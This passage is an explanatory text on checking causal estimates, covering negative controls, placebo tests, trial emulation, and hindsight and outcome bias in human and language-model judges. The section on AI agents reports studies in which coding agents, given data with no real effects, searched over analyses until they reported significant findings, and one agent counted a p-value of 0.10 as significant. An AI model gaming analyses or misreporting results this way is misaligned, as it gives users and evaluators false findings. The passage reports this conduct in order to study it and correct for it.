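The answer of 3 is right only if the two biases are equal. Suppose 40% of unvaccinated patients are frail but only 20% of vaccinated ones, and frailty raises the chance of a fall by 35 points. The bias for falls is then 20% of 35, or 7 points. The bias for infections depends on how much frailty raises the chance of an infection:

| Frailty raises the chance of infection by | Bias in the infection estimate | True effect of the vaccine |
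|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 4 points | 6 points |
| 35 points | 7 points | 3 points |
| 50 points | 10 points | 0 |
| 60 points | 12 points | −2 points |

The clinic's records would show the same 10 and 7 points in every row. The two estimates also vary by chance. If each has a standard error of 2 points and the errors are independent, their difference has a standard error of 2.8 points, so an effect of 3 points would be hard to distinguish from zero even if the biases were equal.

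### Four places to look for a zero

In 2010, Lipsitch and colleagues popularized the term "negative control" for this kind of check. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, summarize their two conditions. The control must have no causal link to the action or outcome whose place it leaves unchanged, and it must be open to the same biases as the variable it replaces. Evaluators can also move the analysis to another time or another group of people. Each check has its own assumptions:

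| Check | Example | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Negative control outcome | The vaccine's "effect" on falls | The vaccine doesn't affect falls, and the hidden differences between patients that affect infections also affect falls |
| Negative control exposure | The "effect" of an eye test on infections | Eye tests don't affect infections, and people who have them differ from others in the same ways as vaccinated people do |
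| Placebo date | The vaccine's "effect" on infections in the winter before people had it | The two groups differed then as they do now, and the earlier infections didn't influence who got vaccinated |
| Placebo unit | The "effect" in towns that never offered the vaccine | The vaccine didn't affect those towns, and the method makes similar errors there |

The placebo date is the easiest to find in most records, but its assumption can fail. If people go to the clinic because they had a bad infection last winter, the vaccinated patients will look less healthy in that winter than they are now.

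Placebo units are most useful when the action covers a whole town or country. The economist Alberto Abadie and colleagues developed a method called synthetic control, which compares the treated town with a weighted average of other towns, chosen to match the treated town's outcomes before the action. The evaluator measures the gap between the two after the action, then repeats the calculation for each of the other towns as if it had been treated. If the action had no effect and the 20 towns were otherwise interchangeable, the treated town would show the largest gap one time in 20. If five of the untreated towns show larger gaps, the AI's estimated effect could easily have arisen by chance.

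Neither a failure nor a pass is conclusive. *Negative controls*, a paper on the method's pitfalls, points out that errors in measuring the control, or in how people were selected into the data, can also produce a false effect. For example, a clinic might record falls more carefully for patients it rarely sees, which would not be evidence of bias in the estimate for infections. A test can also pass because two opposite biases cancel out in the control but not in the main estimate.

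Some methods try to correct the bias without assuming that it is equal for both outcomes. One combines a negative control outcome with a negative control exposure, and *Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness* develops a version for vaccine studies. The method assumes that some function of the control outcome reproduces the hidden factor's influence on the real outcome. This assumption is weaker than assuming equal bias, but the evaluator has to find two valid controls.

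### A vaccine that seemed to work before the influenza season

Jackson and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors*, applied a check of this kind to 72,527 people aged 65 and over, followed during an eight-year period. Earlier studies had found that vaccinated people were much less likely to die during the influenza season. Jackson and colleagues made the same comparison before and after the season, when there is little influenza for the vaccine to prevent. The table gives the risk for vaccinated people divided by the risk for unvaccinated people.

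| | Before the season | During the season | After the season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from any cause | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| Hospital stay for pneumonia | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

A vaccine that prevents influenza should show its largest benefit during the influenza season, but the apparent benefit was largest before the season started. Healthier people had evidently been more likely to get vaccinated. Jackson and colleagues concluded that this bias was large enough to account for all of the apparent benefit during the season. Adjusting for the diagnoses in people's medical records didn't help, because it moved the estimates further from "no effect" before, during and after the season.

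The check discredits the original estimate, but it doesn't show that the vaccine was useless. If we correct the death figure by dividing it by the one from before the season, we get 0.56/0.39, or 1.44, as though the vaccine raised the risk of death by 44%. Dividing by the figure from after the season gives 0.56/0.74, or 0.76, a reduction of 24%. The bias was shrinking over the year, perhaps because people who were close to death in the autumn didn't get vaccinated and many of them had died by the spring. Nobody measured the bias during the season itself, so the check doesn't give us a corrected estimate.

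A failed check can still help researchers find what they missed. MDedge, a medical news service, describes a later study led by Michael L. Jackson, in which vaccinated people seemed to have a 40% lower risk of pneumonia before the flu season. After the team adjusted for frailty and illness, this false benefit almost disappeared. This is encouraging, but if an analyst tries many adjustments and keeps the one that passes, passing is no longer good evidence that the bias is gone, and the analyst needs a new control to test the result.

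### Calibrating an estimate with many controls

The usefulness of a single control depends on how closely its bias resembles the bias in the estimate. Schuemie and colleagues use dozens of controls to estimate how large a method's errors tend to be. They used 37 and 67 drugs known not to cause the outcome in the two examples cited by Bots and colleagues. Since every true effect is zero, the analyst can use the estimates, after allowing for chance, to measure how the method's bias varies from one question to the next.

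Schuemie's method assumes that these biases follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. It then tests the AI's estimate against that curve instead of against zero:

z = (estimate − μ) / √(σ² + SE²)

Suppose the vaccine estimate of 10 points has a standard error of 2, and the controls show an average bias of 4 points with a standard deviation of 3. Without calibration, z is 10/2 = 5, and the result looks certain. Calibration subtracts the average bias, which lowers the estimate to 6 points, and raises the standard error to √(2² + 3²), or about 3.6. The z value is then about 1.7, and a result this far from the average bias would arise about 10% of the time if the vaccine did nothing. The 95% range for the calibrated estimate is about −1 to 13 points.

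The method treats the bias in the estimate as one more draw from the curve. Schuemie's controls are easier to find because they don't each have to share the confounders of the question being studied, but the curve will be wrong for a question with an unusually strong confounder. If frailty matters little for most of the controls but a lot for chest infections, a correction of 4 points is too small.

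Controls with no effect also can't show whether a method would detect a real effect, because a method that always returned zero would pass them all. To test whether it can, researchers can alter the data so that the true effect is known, for instance by doubling the number of falls among vaccinated patients. Li and Ji's reversed messages tested simulated participants in a similar way.

### LaLonde's test and its reassessment

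A stricter test is to compare the estimated average effect with the result of a randomized trial of the same action. The economist Robert LaLonde did this in 1986 using a completed trial of the National Supported Work program. The program gave up to 12 months of training to people with very poor job prospects, chosen at random from those eligible. LaLonde kept the trained participants but replaced the trial's control group with people from two national datasets, then tried to recover the trial's result by statistical adjustment.

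*Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) reports that training raised annual earnings in the trial by about $851 for women and $886 for men. Estimates using the outside comparison groups varied widely and were often large and negative, and statistical tests of model fit gave little help in choosing among them. The groups were very different before the program. In 1975, men in the trial earned an average of about $3,000, while men in the two comparison groups earned $14,000 and $19,000.

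In 1999, Dehejia and Wahba reached a much more hopeful conclusion. They used only the men whose 1974 earnings were also on record and compared them with similar men from the national data. Their estimates were close to the trial's estimate for those men, $1,794. Imbens and Xu repeated the exercise with ten methods, most of them modern, before and after removing people who had no good counterpart in the other group. Their two comparison groups come from the Current Population Survey (CPS) and the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID).

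| Comparison group | Trial's estimate | Estimates without the trial's control group |
|---|---|---|
| CPS, everyone | $1,794 | All positive, several close to the trial's |
| CPS, after removals | $1,911 | Centred near the trial's |
| PSID, everyone | $1,794 | From $4 to $2,420 |
| PSID, after removals | $306 | All negative, though too imprecise to rule out the trial's |

The removals made the methods give similar estimates in both groups, but those estimates were roughly right only in the first. With LaLonde's original, larger sample of men, most of the estimates were negative and did not match the trial. The combination that Dehejia and Wahba made famous seems to be an exception.

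Imbens and Xu then ran a placebo test on 1975 earnings, which the program couldn't have changed because it came later. Every method still estimated a large negative effect, even in the CPS data, where the estimates of the program's effect had been about right. A researcher without the trial would therefore have had good reason to reject a nearly correct estimate.

Part of the explanation is that the placebo test can't adjust for 1975 earnings, since they are its outcome. It may therefore fail because 1975 earnings are an important confounder, even though the main analysis adjusts for them. Subtracting the 1975 earnings gap from the gap after the program would not have corrected the estimate either. In the CPS data, trained men earned $8,497 less than the comparison group after the program and $12,118 less in 1975, which implies a gain of $3,621, about twice the trial's estimate.

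### Emulating drug trials with insurance records

Medical researchers have since made such comparisons on a larger scale. In a target trial emulation, they write down a trial's plan (whom it enrols, which treatments it compares, what it measures and for how long) and follow it as closely as they can with existing records. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reports the results of RCT-DUPLICATE, which emulated 32 drug trials using three American insurance claims databases. The team matched patients who started one drug with patients who started the other, balancing more than 100 characteristics, and registered each plan before looking at the results.

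Each pair of results was compared in several ways. One was the standardized difference, which is the gap between the two estimates divided by the standard error of that gap. A pair agrees if the gap is less than 1.96 standard errors.

| | All 32 trials | 16 closely emulated | 16 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the estimates | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Same conclusion about significance, fully or in part | 75% | 94% | 56% |
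| Database estimate inside the trial's 95% interval | 66% | 88% | 50% |
| Standardized difference below 1.96 | 75% | 88% | 69% |

These are good results, but the team had chosen trials that looked feasible to emulate, and afterwards decided what counted as a close emulation. Imprecise estimates also count as agreeing more easily under the standardized difference. In the DAPA-CKD trial, the drug cut the risk of the outcome by 39%. The database study found a 20% reduction, with an interval from a 48% reduction to a 26% increase, yet the two results still count as agreeing.

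Some pairs disagreed because the trial and the database study were estimating different effects. In the IMPACT trial of a treatment for chronic lung disease, patients had to stop their usual medication when they joined, which can cause a temporary worsening. The trial found that the treatment reduced the outcome by 15%, while the database study, whose patients were in ordinary care, found an increase of 13%. Heyard, Held and colleagues (2023) examined 29 of the pairs in *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials*. They measured disagreement on a scale where 1 means no more than chance would produce. The value fell from 1.9 to 1.003 when they accounted for three features of the trials: making patients stop existing treatment, starting treatment in hospital (which claims data don't show), and effects that take a long time to appear. They had searched 1,024 combinations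 of features to explain only 29 pairs, so these three probably explain less of the disagreement than the drop suggests.

A larger review, *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), supports the general pattern. It covers 106 pairs of emulations and trials, including 29 from RCT-DUPLICATE. By the standardized difference, 79% of the pairs agreed, but the correlation was only 0.58, compared with 0.83 among the 62 close emulations. The emulations were off by only about 3% on average, because errors in opposite directions offset each other, but 41% of them missed the trial's estimate by 20% or more.

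### Did passing the checks predict agreement with the trial?

RCT-DUPLICATE included 35 control outcomes, some that the drug shouldn't affect and some for which other studies had established the direction of its effect. The results were as expected for 83% of them. But Wang and Schneeweiss report that five of the six emulations with a failed control agreed strongly with their trials.

There is also no sign that passing the controls predicted agreement with the trial. We can match 31 of the controls to 26 emulations that have an overall result. Of the 21 emulations that passed all their controls, 16 (76%) agreed with the trial by the standardized difference, as did 4 of the 5 that failed one. Five failures are too few to show that the checks are worthless.

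One reason is that these checks test for bias, and bias wasn't the only cause of disagreement. The negative control for IMPACT was pneumonia, which the team expected to be about equally common with either treatment. It was, but that result couldn't show that the trial had made patients stop their medication.

Another reason is that some controls were poorly suited to detecting the likely bias. The team comparing a database study with SAVOR-TIMI, a trial of a diabetes drug, expected bias in the database study because the comparison drugs were much cheaper, so patients' wealth might influence both which drug they got and how they fared. The trial found no effect on heart disease, whereas the database study found a 19% reduction. The control was severe low blood sugar, which the drug should reduce. A bias in favour of the drug would make that reduction look larger, so the study would pass this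 check despite the bias.

### AI agents that choose their own analysis

An AI can now do all of this work. *Causal-Copilot* (2025) describes an agent that selects and runs more than 20 methods of causal analysis. The survey *Causal MAS* (2025) describes teams of agents that emulate trials from health records, with separate agents acting as the trial designer, the data specialist and the clinician. This makes it easy to produce many estimates and search through them for one that looks good.

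Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four frontier agents simulated data in which every effect was zero and asked for one compelling, defensible finding. A test chosen in advance would give a significant result 5% of the time. The agents reported significant results 54% (Claude Opus 5.5) to 98% of the time. Some tried to correct for having run several tests, but this didn't solve the problem, because the set of tests they corrected for also depended on the data.

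Gunsilius and colleagues use the fact that an agent can be reset. They run it again on many random subsamples of the data and count how often it chooses the same analysis, both overall and when that analysis happens to look favourable. The ratio of the two frequencies is λ. If the true effect is zero, a valid p-value falls below t with probability t, so Bayes' rule gives

P(p ≤ t | chosen) = P(chosen | p ≤ t) × t / P(chosen) = λt

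Suppose an agent reports a p-value of 0.03. If it picks that analysis in 30% of the favourable subsamples but only 15% of all subsamples, the ratio λ is 2, and multiplying the p-value by λ gives a corrected value of 0.06. On real data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna tried to limit its search but still chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. In simulations, the correction reduced the rate of false findings to nearly 5%.

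The method corrects only for the agent's search over analyses. It assumes that the p-value would have been valid if the agent had fixed the analysis in advance, which is not true of a confounded comparison. An agent that always ran the same confounded comparison of vaccinated and unvaccinated patients would have a λ of 1 and still be wrong about the vaccine, so an evaluator also needs negative controls.

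How much agents distort an analysis seems to depend on what people ask them to do. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), Gunsilius and colleagues gave agents with opposing prior beliefs the same data in four fields, and the agents often reached opposite conclusions. Many of their reports passed a methodological review because each was defensible and reviewers could not see the alternatives the agent had dropped. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) found less distortion. When its two agents had to look for the defensible analysis that best fitted a given hypothesis, the share of estimates significantly below zero rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other, both within the margin of error. One agent mostly changed its verdict instead, in one case by counting a p-value of 0.10 as significant. An evaluator can catch that by reading the numbers and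 ignoring the conclusion. The agents in the first study were free to choose the question as well as the method, which may be why it found so much more distortion.

Human researchers have the same opportunity. Wang, Tang and colleagues note that every emulation in their review came after the trial's publication and that only 35% of the studies had a public protocol, so teams whose results didn't match the trial's may not have published them. They cite an earlier comparison by Hemkens and colleagues, in which observational studies published before the corresponding trials markedly overestimated the benefits, although many of those studies were also less carefully designed. RCT-DUPLICATE predicted the results of two trials before they were public, and both predictions agreed with the trials, but that is a small sample.

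A further problem with testing AI agents is that they may have been exposed to the correct answer during training. Chou et al. (2026), in *A Human-Augmenting Agentic Workflow for Observational Causal Inference*, scored an agent on LaLonde's data against the trial's estimate of $1,794, a figure that could be in any model's training data. They therefore also made disguised versions of the data by resampling it and renaming the columns. In these versions they shifted the trained men's earnings to change the true effect, so that an answer still near $1,794 would show that the agent had recalled the figure.

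Other teams test the agent's work before it reaches real data. In *Automated Synthesis and Adversarial Validation of Executable Causal Research Pipelines* (2026), agents generate artificial patient data that violate an assumption of the planned analysis, and the code has to detect the violation. This can catch code that would overlook a hospital where no frail patient got the drug, but it can't make the code detect frailty that nobody recorded. *CausalVerify* (2026) checks whether an AI's whole analysis arrives at an estimate that the benchmark fixed beforehand. This is a good test of competence, but if that estimate is confounded, an analysis that reproduces it still gets full marks.

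### Weak tests and tests the AI picks for itself

A method can pass a check because there is too little data to detect its bias. Suppose the falls estimate is biased by 7 points and has a standard error of 5. The result will be statistically significant only about 29% of the time, so the AI's method will pass about 71% of the time. With a standard error of 2, it would pass only about 6% of the time.

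In two emulations, the RCT-DUPLICATE team expected major bleeding to be about equally common in both groups. The ratio was 0.68 in RECORD1 (interval 0.40 to 1.17), which they counted as a pass, and 0.91 in RE-LY (interval 0.84 to 0.98), which they counted as a failure. The RE-LY estimate was much closer to 1 but failed because it was more precise. Bots and colleagues recommend deciding beforehand what will count as a null result. An evaluator might require the whole interval to lie within 2 points of zero, so that an imprecise check counts as inconclusive rather than as a pass.

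Even precise checks can mislead if the AI chooses them itself. If each control has a 6% chance of passing, an AI that tries 20 independent controls has a more than 70% chance of finding at least one that passes, and it can leave the others out of its report. It can also choose a control that frailty doesn't affect, such as whether a patient's birthday falls in an even month, which would pass even if frailty biased the main estimate.

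The evaluator should therefore choose the controls herself, before she sees the estimate, and write down which bias each is meant to detect. She can also give the agent several outcomes under neutral names and have it analyse them all in the same way, so that it can't treat the controls differently from the real outcome. But an agent that doesn't know what a variable means may adjust for the wrong things. Alternatively, she can let the agent finish its analysis and then rerun its code, unchanged, on controls it never saw.

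### From a sound average to one patient

Observational estimates seem to get worse as the groups get smaller. Imbens and Xu estimated the effect of job training on earnings for men with each trained participant's characteristics. The estimates ranged from −$236 to $3,817 when they used the trial's control group, and from −$5,667 to $7,102 when they used the CPS data instead. The average CPS estimate was nearly right, but for more than a quarter of the men the estimate was negative, probably wrongly.

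Even perfect estimates for such groups would be averages. Suppose the vaccine passes every check, and a large trial then confirms that 80% of people like the 80-year-old woman avoid a chest infection with it and 70% without it. As in the 60/40 trial, these rates only show that the share of people the vaccine protects is between 10% and 30%. She was unvaccinated and got infected, so if she is typical of the 30% who get infected without the vaccine, the chance that it would have protected her is between one third and 1. That range is consistent with both the AI's "probably" and "probably not", and another placebo test wouldn't narrow it.

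## How knowing the outcome distorts human and AI judges

An evaluator with no trial, replay or trusted causal model can still ask people to rate an AI's answer. Suppose a woman died of sepsis after her doctors withheld steroids, and an AI tells her family that the drug would have saved her. A panel of doctors can grade the answer, but they too have to imagine the outcome with steroids. Knowing that she died also changes how they see her earlier chances of survival and her doctors' decision, which can make a wrong answer look right.

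### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, after learning an outcome, that it was more foreseeable than it was. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision by its result, even when the result gives no new information about the decision's quality. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) explains how experimenters separate the two. They test for hindsight bias by checking whether learning an outcome changes how probable people think it was. To test for outcome bias, they hold the probabilities constant, and sometimes state them, so that only the outcome can explain a change in the rating of the decision.

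Suppose the woman's risk of dying without steroids was 40%. One AI puts it at 40% and another at 80%. A doctor on the panel, knowing that she died, estimates the risk at about 65%. That is closer to 80%, so the doctor gives the less accurate AI the higher mark. The error would partly cancel if the panel also reviewed patients who survived, because survival would make the risk seem lower than it was. But hospitals and courts examine deaths far more often than recoveries.

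Outcome bias can lead the panel to reward a different mistake. Suppose patients like her survive 60% of the time without steroids and 55% of the time with them, so withholding the drug was reasonable. Because she died, the panel rates the decision as poor, and "steroids would have saved her" then sounds plausible, although the figures don't justify such confidence. But if the doctors come to see her death as inevitable because she was so ill, they will prefer the opposite answer, "she would have died anyway". Because the biases can favour either answer, an evaluator can't correct for them by subtracting a fixed amount from the panel's marks.

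### What the experiments found

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff ran the founding experiments on hindsight bias in 1975. In one, people read about a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimated the probabilities of four possible outcomes. Those who weren't told how the war ended put the chance of a British victory at about 34% on average, while those who were told the British had won put it at about 57%. Other groups were told that one of the other outcomes had occurred, and they tended to rate that outcome as more likely. In another experiment, people who knew the outcome had to estimate the probability that people who didn't know it would give, and their estimates were still too high.

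Later attempts to repeat this have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), repeated one of the 1975 experiments with 890 people and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. It also repeated a 1977 experiment by Slovic and Fischhoff with 608 people and found an effect of 0.40, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*. The failures, by Pinto in 2024 and by Seda and colleagues in 2025, are a reason for caution about the original experiment. They are weaker evidence against hindsight bias in general, because Guilbault and colleagues' 2004 meta-analysis of 95 studies found an average effect of about 0.39.

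The evidence for outcome bias is more consistent. Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students 15 medical decisions that differed only in who decided and in the outcome. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated one of these cases with 692 people, each of whom saw one version. In this case, a 55-year-old man with heart pain can have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. He or his doctor decides to go ahead. Participants rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct).

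| Who decided | Average rating after success | Average rating after failure | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| The patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

These effects are large, though the average participant considered the decision correct even after a failure. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment as part of a survey of 2,058 Americans. The average rating was 1.66 after success and 0.88 after failure.

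Most participants thought the outcome should count, with average answers above 4 on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). But the 44 who said it shouldn't count also rated the decision 0.75 points higher after a success than after a failure. An evaluator therefore can't remove the bias by choosing raters who think the outcome shouldn't count. Aiyer and colleagues point out that neither study had a group that saw no outcome, so we don't know how much success raises ratings and how much failure lowers them.

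The bypass case shows why rating a decision is a poor substitute for answering a counterfactual question. If 8% of patients die at once and the rest live another 15 years, patients who have the operation live 13.8 more years on average, compared with 10 without it, so choosing it was sensible. But if the man died on the operating table, he would almost certainly have lived longer without it. An AI that says both things is right, but a judge who equates a bad result with a bad decision may think it has contradicted itself.

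Knowing the outcome also distorts experts' judgments. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, showed 112 anesthesiologists 21 cases in which patients had come to harm. Each case had a second version that changed only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the reverse change raised it by 28. PsyPost's *Even seasoned pilots fall prey to outcome bias* reports a similar finding in a study of 60 pilots qualified to fly on instruments.

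### Experts and the pasts they find plausible

Knowing more about a subject can add another source of error, because experts have theories about how things work. In *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* (1999), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reports that the political outlook of specialists in world politics predicted which counterfactual claims they accepted. One claim was that Soviet communism would have become milder if the party had removed Stalin in the 1920s. Specialists who considered the system repressive by nature tended to reject the claim, while those who put more blame on Stalin took it more seriously. Tetlock also described imaginary archival discoveries to the specialists, who found more fault with the research when its conclusions went against their theory.

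An AI's answer about Stalin could therefore get high marks from one panel and low marks from another. Judges who share a theory may agree closely, but as with rubrics for open-ended questions, their agreement doesn't show that their causal assumptions are right. Researchers also can't check the answer by rerunning Soviet history, as they can with the simulated games used to test human forecasters.

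### Language models as judges

Evaluators increasingly use language models to mark answers, which would help if irrelevant outcomes didn't affect the models' ratings. Wang and Redelmeier (2024) test this most directly in *Cognitive biases and artificial intelligence*. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to answer as 500 imaginary clinicians, each of whom saw two versions of the same medical case. GPT-4 rated the treatment as inappropriate 85% of the time when the patient did badly and 0% of the time when the patient did well. Wang and Redelmeier call this hindsight bias, but outcome bias fits better because GPT-4 was rating a treatment.

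GPT-4 erred in the same direction as people, and by much more than the anesthesiologists, whose ratings moved by about 30 points. The comparison is rough because the cases were different. The sample of 500 clinicians is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a single model played all of them and the test used one case. Petrova (2025), in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, reports that Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro had a different pattern of biases and in some tests erred in the opposite direction from people. Both models are several generations old, so these results are a reason to test current judges but don't measure how biased those judges are.

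Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, tested newer judges on a task where the right answer could be determined. AI agents had to write a test that detects a bug in a program, one that should fail while the bug is there and pass once the bug is fixed. The agents didn't have the fix, so judging their work involved asking what the test would do if the code were different. The researchers found out by running the repaired code for 1,255 attempts, of which 208 produced a good test.

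The main judge was Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model. It read each agent's transcript and rated the quality of the work, sometimes with extra information such as the verdict, which was the result the researchers got when they ran the test on the faulty code. A good test should fail on the faulty code, but only 29% of the tests that did were good, so the verdict was relevant but not decisive. The table reports AUC, the chance that the judge scores a good attempt above a bad one, where 0.5 is guessing.

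| What the judge saw | AUC of its ratings alone | AUC its ratings added to the verdict and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.728 | 0.050 |
| Transcript and the correct repair | 0.744 | 0.052 |
| Transcript and the verdict | 0.831 | 0.056 |
| Transcript without the tools' output | 0.718 | 0.036 |

Showing the judge the verdict made its ratings look much better. But a simple statistical model that used only the verdict and the cost of the attempt had an AUC of 0.826. When Yan and colleagues added the judge's ratings to that model, the ratings improved it by about the same amount whether or not the judge had seen the verdict. When the judge had seen the verdict, its ratings mostly repeated it, so an evaluator who counted the rating and the verdict separately would be counting the verdict twice.

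Each verdict was true and carried information about the work, so this isn't a clean test of outcome bias. To measure the bias, the researchers would have had to show the judge the same transcript with different verdicts. Other context can shift ratings too. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), AI judges rated the same answer differently when they could also see peer context.

### When the model already knows what happened

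The leakage that can spoil forecasts of trials also affects judges, because a language model may remember an outcome that nobody showed it. This differs from bias in judging, which concerns how a judge uses an outcome it knows. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes a model that was asked, with no documents to read, which direction Amazon's capital spending went in the third quarter of 2020. The model gave "up" a probability of about 97%, and spending had risen sharply.

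The paper tests for this by letting the model answer "up", "down" or "unknown" and adding the probabilities of "up" and "down". A total near 1 means the model answers as if it remembers the outcome, and a total near 0 means it doesn't. *HindsightBench* (2026) offers a similar audit that needs no access to a model's internal probabilities and costs $19 to $30 for a mid-priced commercial model. It cites earlier work in which models kept their advantage from knowing later events even after researchers removed the companies' names.

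Hiding the outcome from a judge is useless if the judge can recall it. Recall can also conceal bias. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) measures hindsight bias by whether a model's estimate moves towards the true value in the treated condition. If the model had memorized that value, its estimate would be close to the truth in both conditions and the measured bias would be too small. Invented cases avoid both problems. In real cases, no training text records the result of an action that nobody took, but many texts contain opinions about it, most of them written by people who knew how the actual events had ended.

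### When outcomes are good evidence

It would be a mistake to tell judges to ignore outcomes altogether. Suppose one surgeon in ten is careless, and patients die in 20% of careless operations and 5% of careful ones. If a patient dies, the probability that the surgeon was careless rises from 10% to

0.1 × 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 31%

Rating this surgeon lower after the death is reasonable, because the outcome is evidence about something the judge couldn't see. This argument is weaker for the bypass experiments, which stated the risk of the operation and gave the decision-maker no private information. Still, failure lowered the ratings of doctors more than those of patients, perhaps because some participants suspected the doctor had missed something.

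Outcomes can also improve the feedback that trains an AI. Developers commonly ask people to rate a chatbot's reply right after reading it, which rewards replies that sound helpful. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, instead simulate what happens next and then ask for the rating. For example, a shopper wants a television with a certain feature, and the chatbot wrongly implies that one of the televisions has it. The reply seems good until the shopper buys that television and finds the feature missing. In tests that included a study with human participants, chatbots trained on this delayed feedback served users better than those trained on immediate ratings.

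This strongly supports showing consequences to raters, but the support depends on what the consequences reveal. The television never had the feature, so the disappointed shopper has learned something that was already true when the chatbot replied. If she had bought a suitable television and lightning had later destroyed it, her disappointment wouldn't show whether the advice was good. Simulating many continuations would help average out such luck. To estimate what would have happened if she had bought a different television, the developer would have to simulate that purchase too, and the quality of the estimate would depend on the simulator.

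Training an agent on judgments of its individual steps carries the same risk. In *AgentEvolver* (2025), a language model reads a task, the agent's steps and the final score, then judges how much each step contributed. The system combines these judgments with a separate reward for the outcome, and the paper describes the two as independent. But the judge has seen the score, so if it behaves like the informed judge in the study by Yan and colleagues, the outcome will count twice.

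A judge swayed by the score would praise the steps of a lucky run and fault those of an unlucky one. *AgentLens* (2026) calls successful programming runs with a poor process "Lucky Passes", and classes 54.9% of the failed runs it examined as close enough to a good process that they might be recoverable. *trajectory-judge* (2026) cites studies in which checks of the final result gave credit to runs that had broken the required procedure. Replaying a run from each step would show which steps affected the outcome.

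### Hiding the outcome and recording judgments early

Hiding the outcome works better than asking judges to be fair, because they can't be swayed by a result they don't know. But it leaves other biases in place. *ValueBlindBench* (2026) concerns AI judges that assess investment arguments before the returns are known. It warns that these judges favour long, confident text that imitates the marking scheme, whether or not the reasoning is sound. It proposes tests that a judge must pass before anyone publishes a ranking based on its scores.

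Hiding the outcome has a more serious drawback for questions about one patient, because the outcome is part of the question. Without the death, "Would she have lived with steroids, given that she died without them?" becomes "Would steroids help a patient like her?" An evaluator can get round this by asking judges who don't know the outcome to estimate the chances of survival with and without steroids, and to say whether steroids could ever cause a death. Suppose they say 60%, 40% and no. Steroids then save 20% of such patients, and 60% die without them, so the chance that steroids would have saved a woman who died untreated is 20/60, or one third. The evaluator uses the death only in this calculation, so the judges' estimates may still be wrong, but not because they knew she died.

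Recording judgments beforehand also protects against hindsight. If the panel writes down a 40% risk when the patient arrives, nobody can later remember it as 65%. The panel should record a forecast for each treatment, since the outcome will test only one of them. But people often think of a counterfactual question only after something has gone wrong, when it is too late to record a forecast. The best substitute is then a new group of judges who read the file only up to the moment of the decision, provided that nobody wrote or selected the notes with the outcome in mind.

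### Considering alternatives and varying the outcome

Asking judges who already know the outcome to consider alternatives can reduce hindsight bias. It did so in *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias* (1988), where Arkes and colleagues had neuropsychologists give a reason why each possible diagnosis might be right. But in *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker found that people who had to think of ten ways an event could have ended differently showed more hindsight bias than people who had to think of two. They apparently took the difficulty of finding ten as a sign that the actual ending was inevitable.

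Imagining alternative outcomes can also overcorrect for hindsight bias. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, Tetlock and Lebow (2001) asked experts how likely it had been that the Cuban missile crisis would end in violence. Experts who broke this possibility down into specific scenarios gave it a higher probability than those who considered it as a whole. Judges who consider a vivid list of alternatives may therefore overrate them, which could favor an AI that writes long, detailed counterfactual stories.

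General warnings do little to reduce bias in language models. In *Forewarning Artificial Intelligence about Cognitive Biases*, Wang and Redelmeier (2025) added a sentence to an OpenAI model's prompt asking it to keep cognitive biases in mind. Its replies became 50% longer and mentioned such biases over 100 times more often, but overall bias fell by only 6.9%. A judge may therefore discuss outcome bias at length and still be almost as biased as if it had never mentioned it.

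The most informative check is to show a judge the same decision with different outcomes and compare the ratings. Each human judge should see only one version, because some of Baron and Hershey's participants remembered their earlier rating and repeated it. A language model can rate both versions in separate conversations. If both versions contain everything the decision-maker knew and did, the rating should stay the same, so the average difference measures the outcome bias.

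Learning the outcome should sometimes change which answer a judge prefers to a counterfactual question, and the evaluator has to know by how much. Suppose she invents a population with the results of the 60/40 trial in which the treatment hurts nobody. The chance that the outcome would have been different without treatment is then one third for a treated patient who recovered and zero for one who didn't, so a judge should prefer answers of 33% and 0%. If it prefers 70% and 0%, it gives the treatment too much credit for the recovery, by about 37 percentage points.
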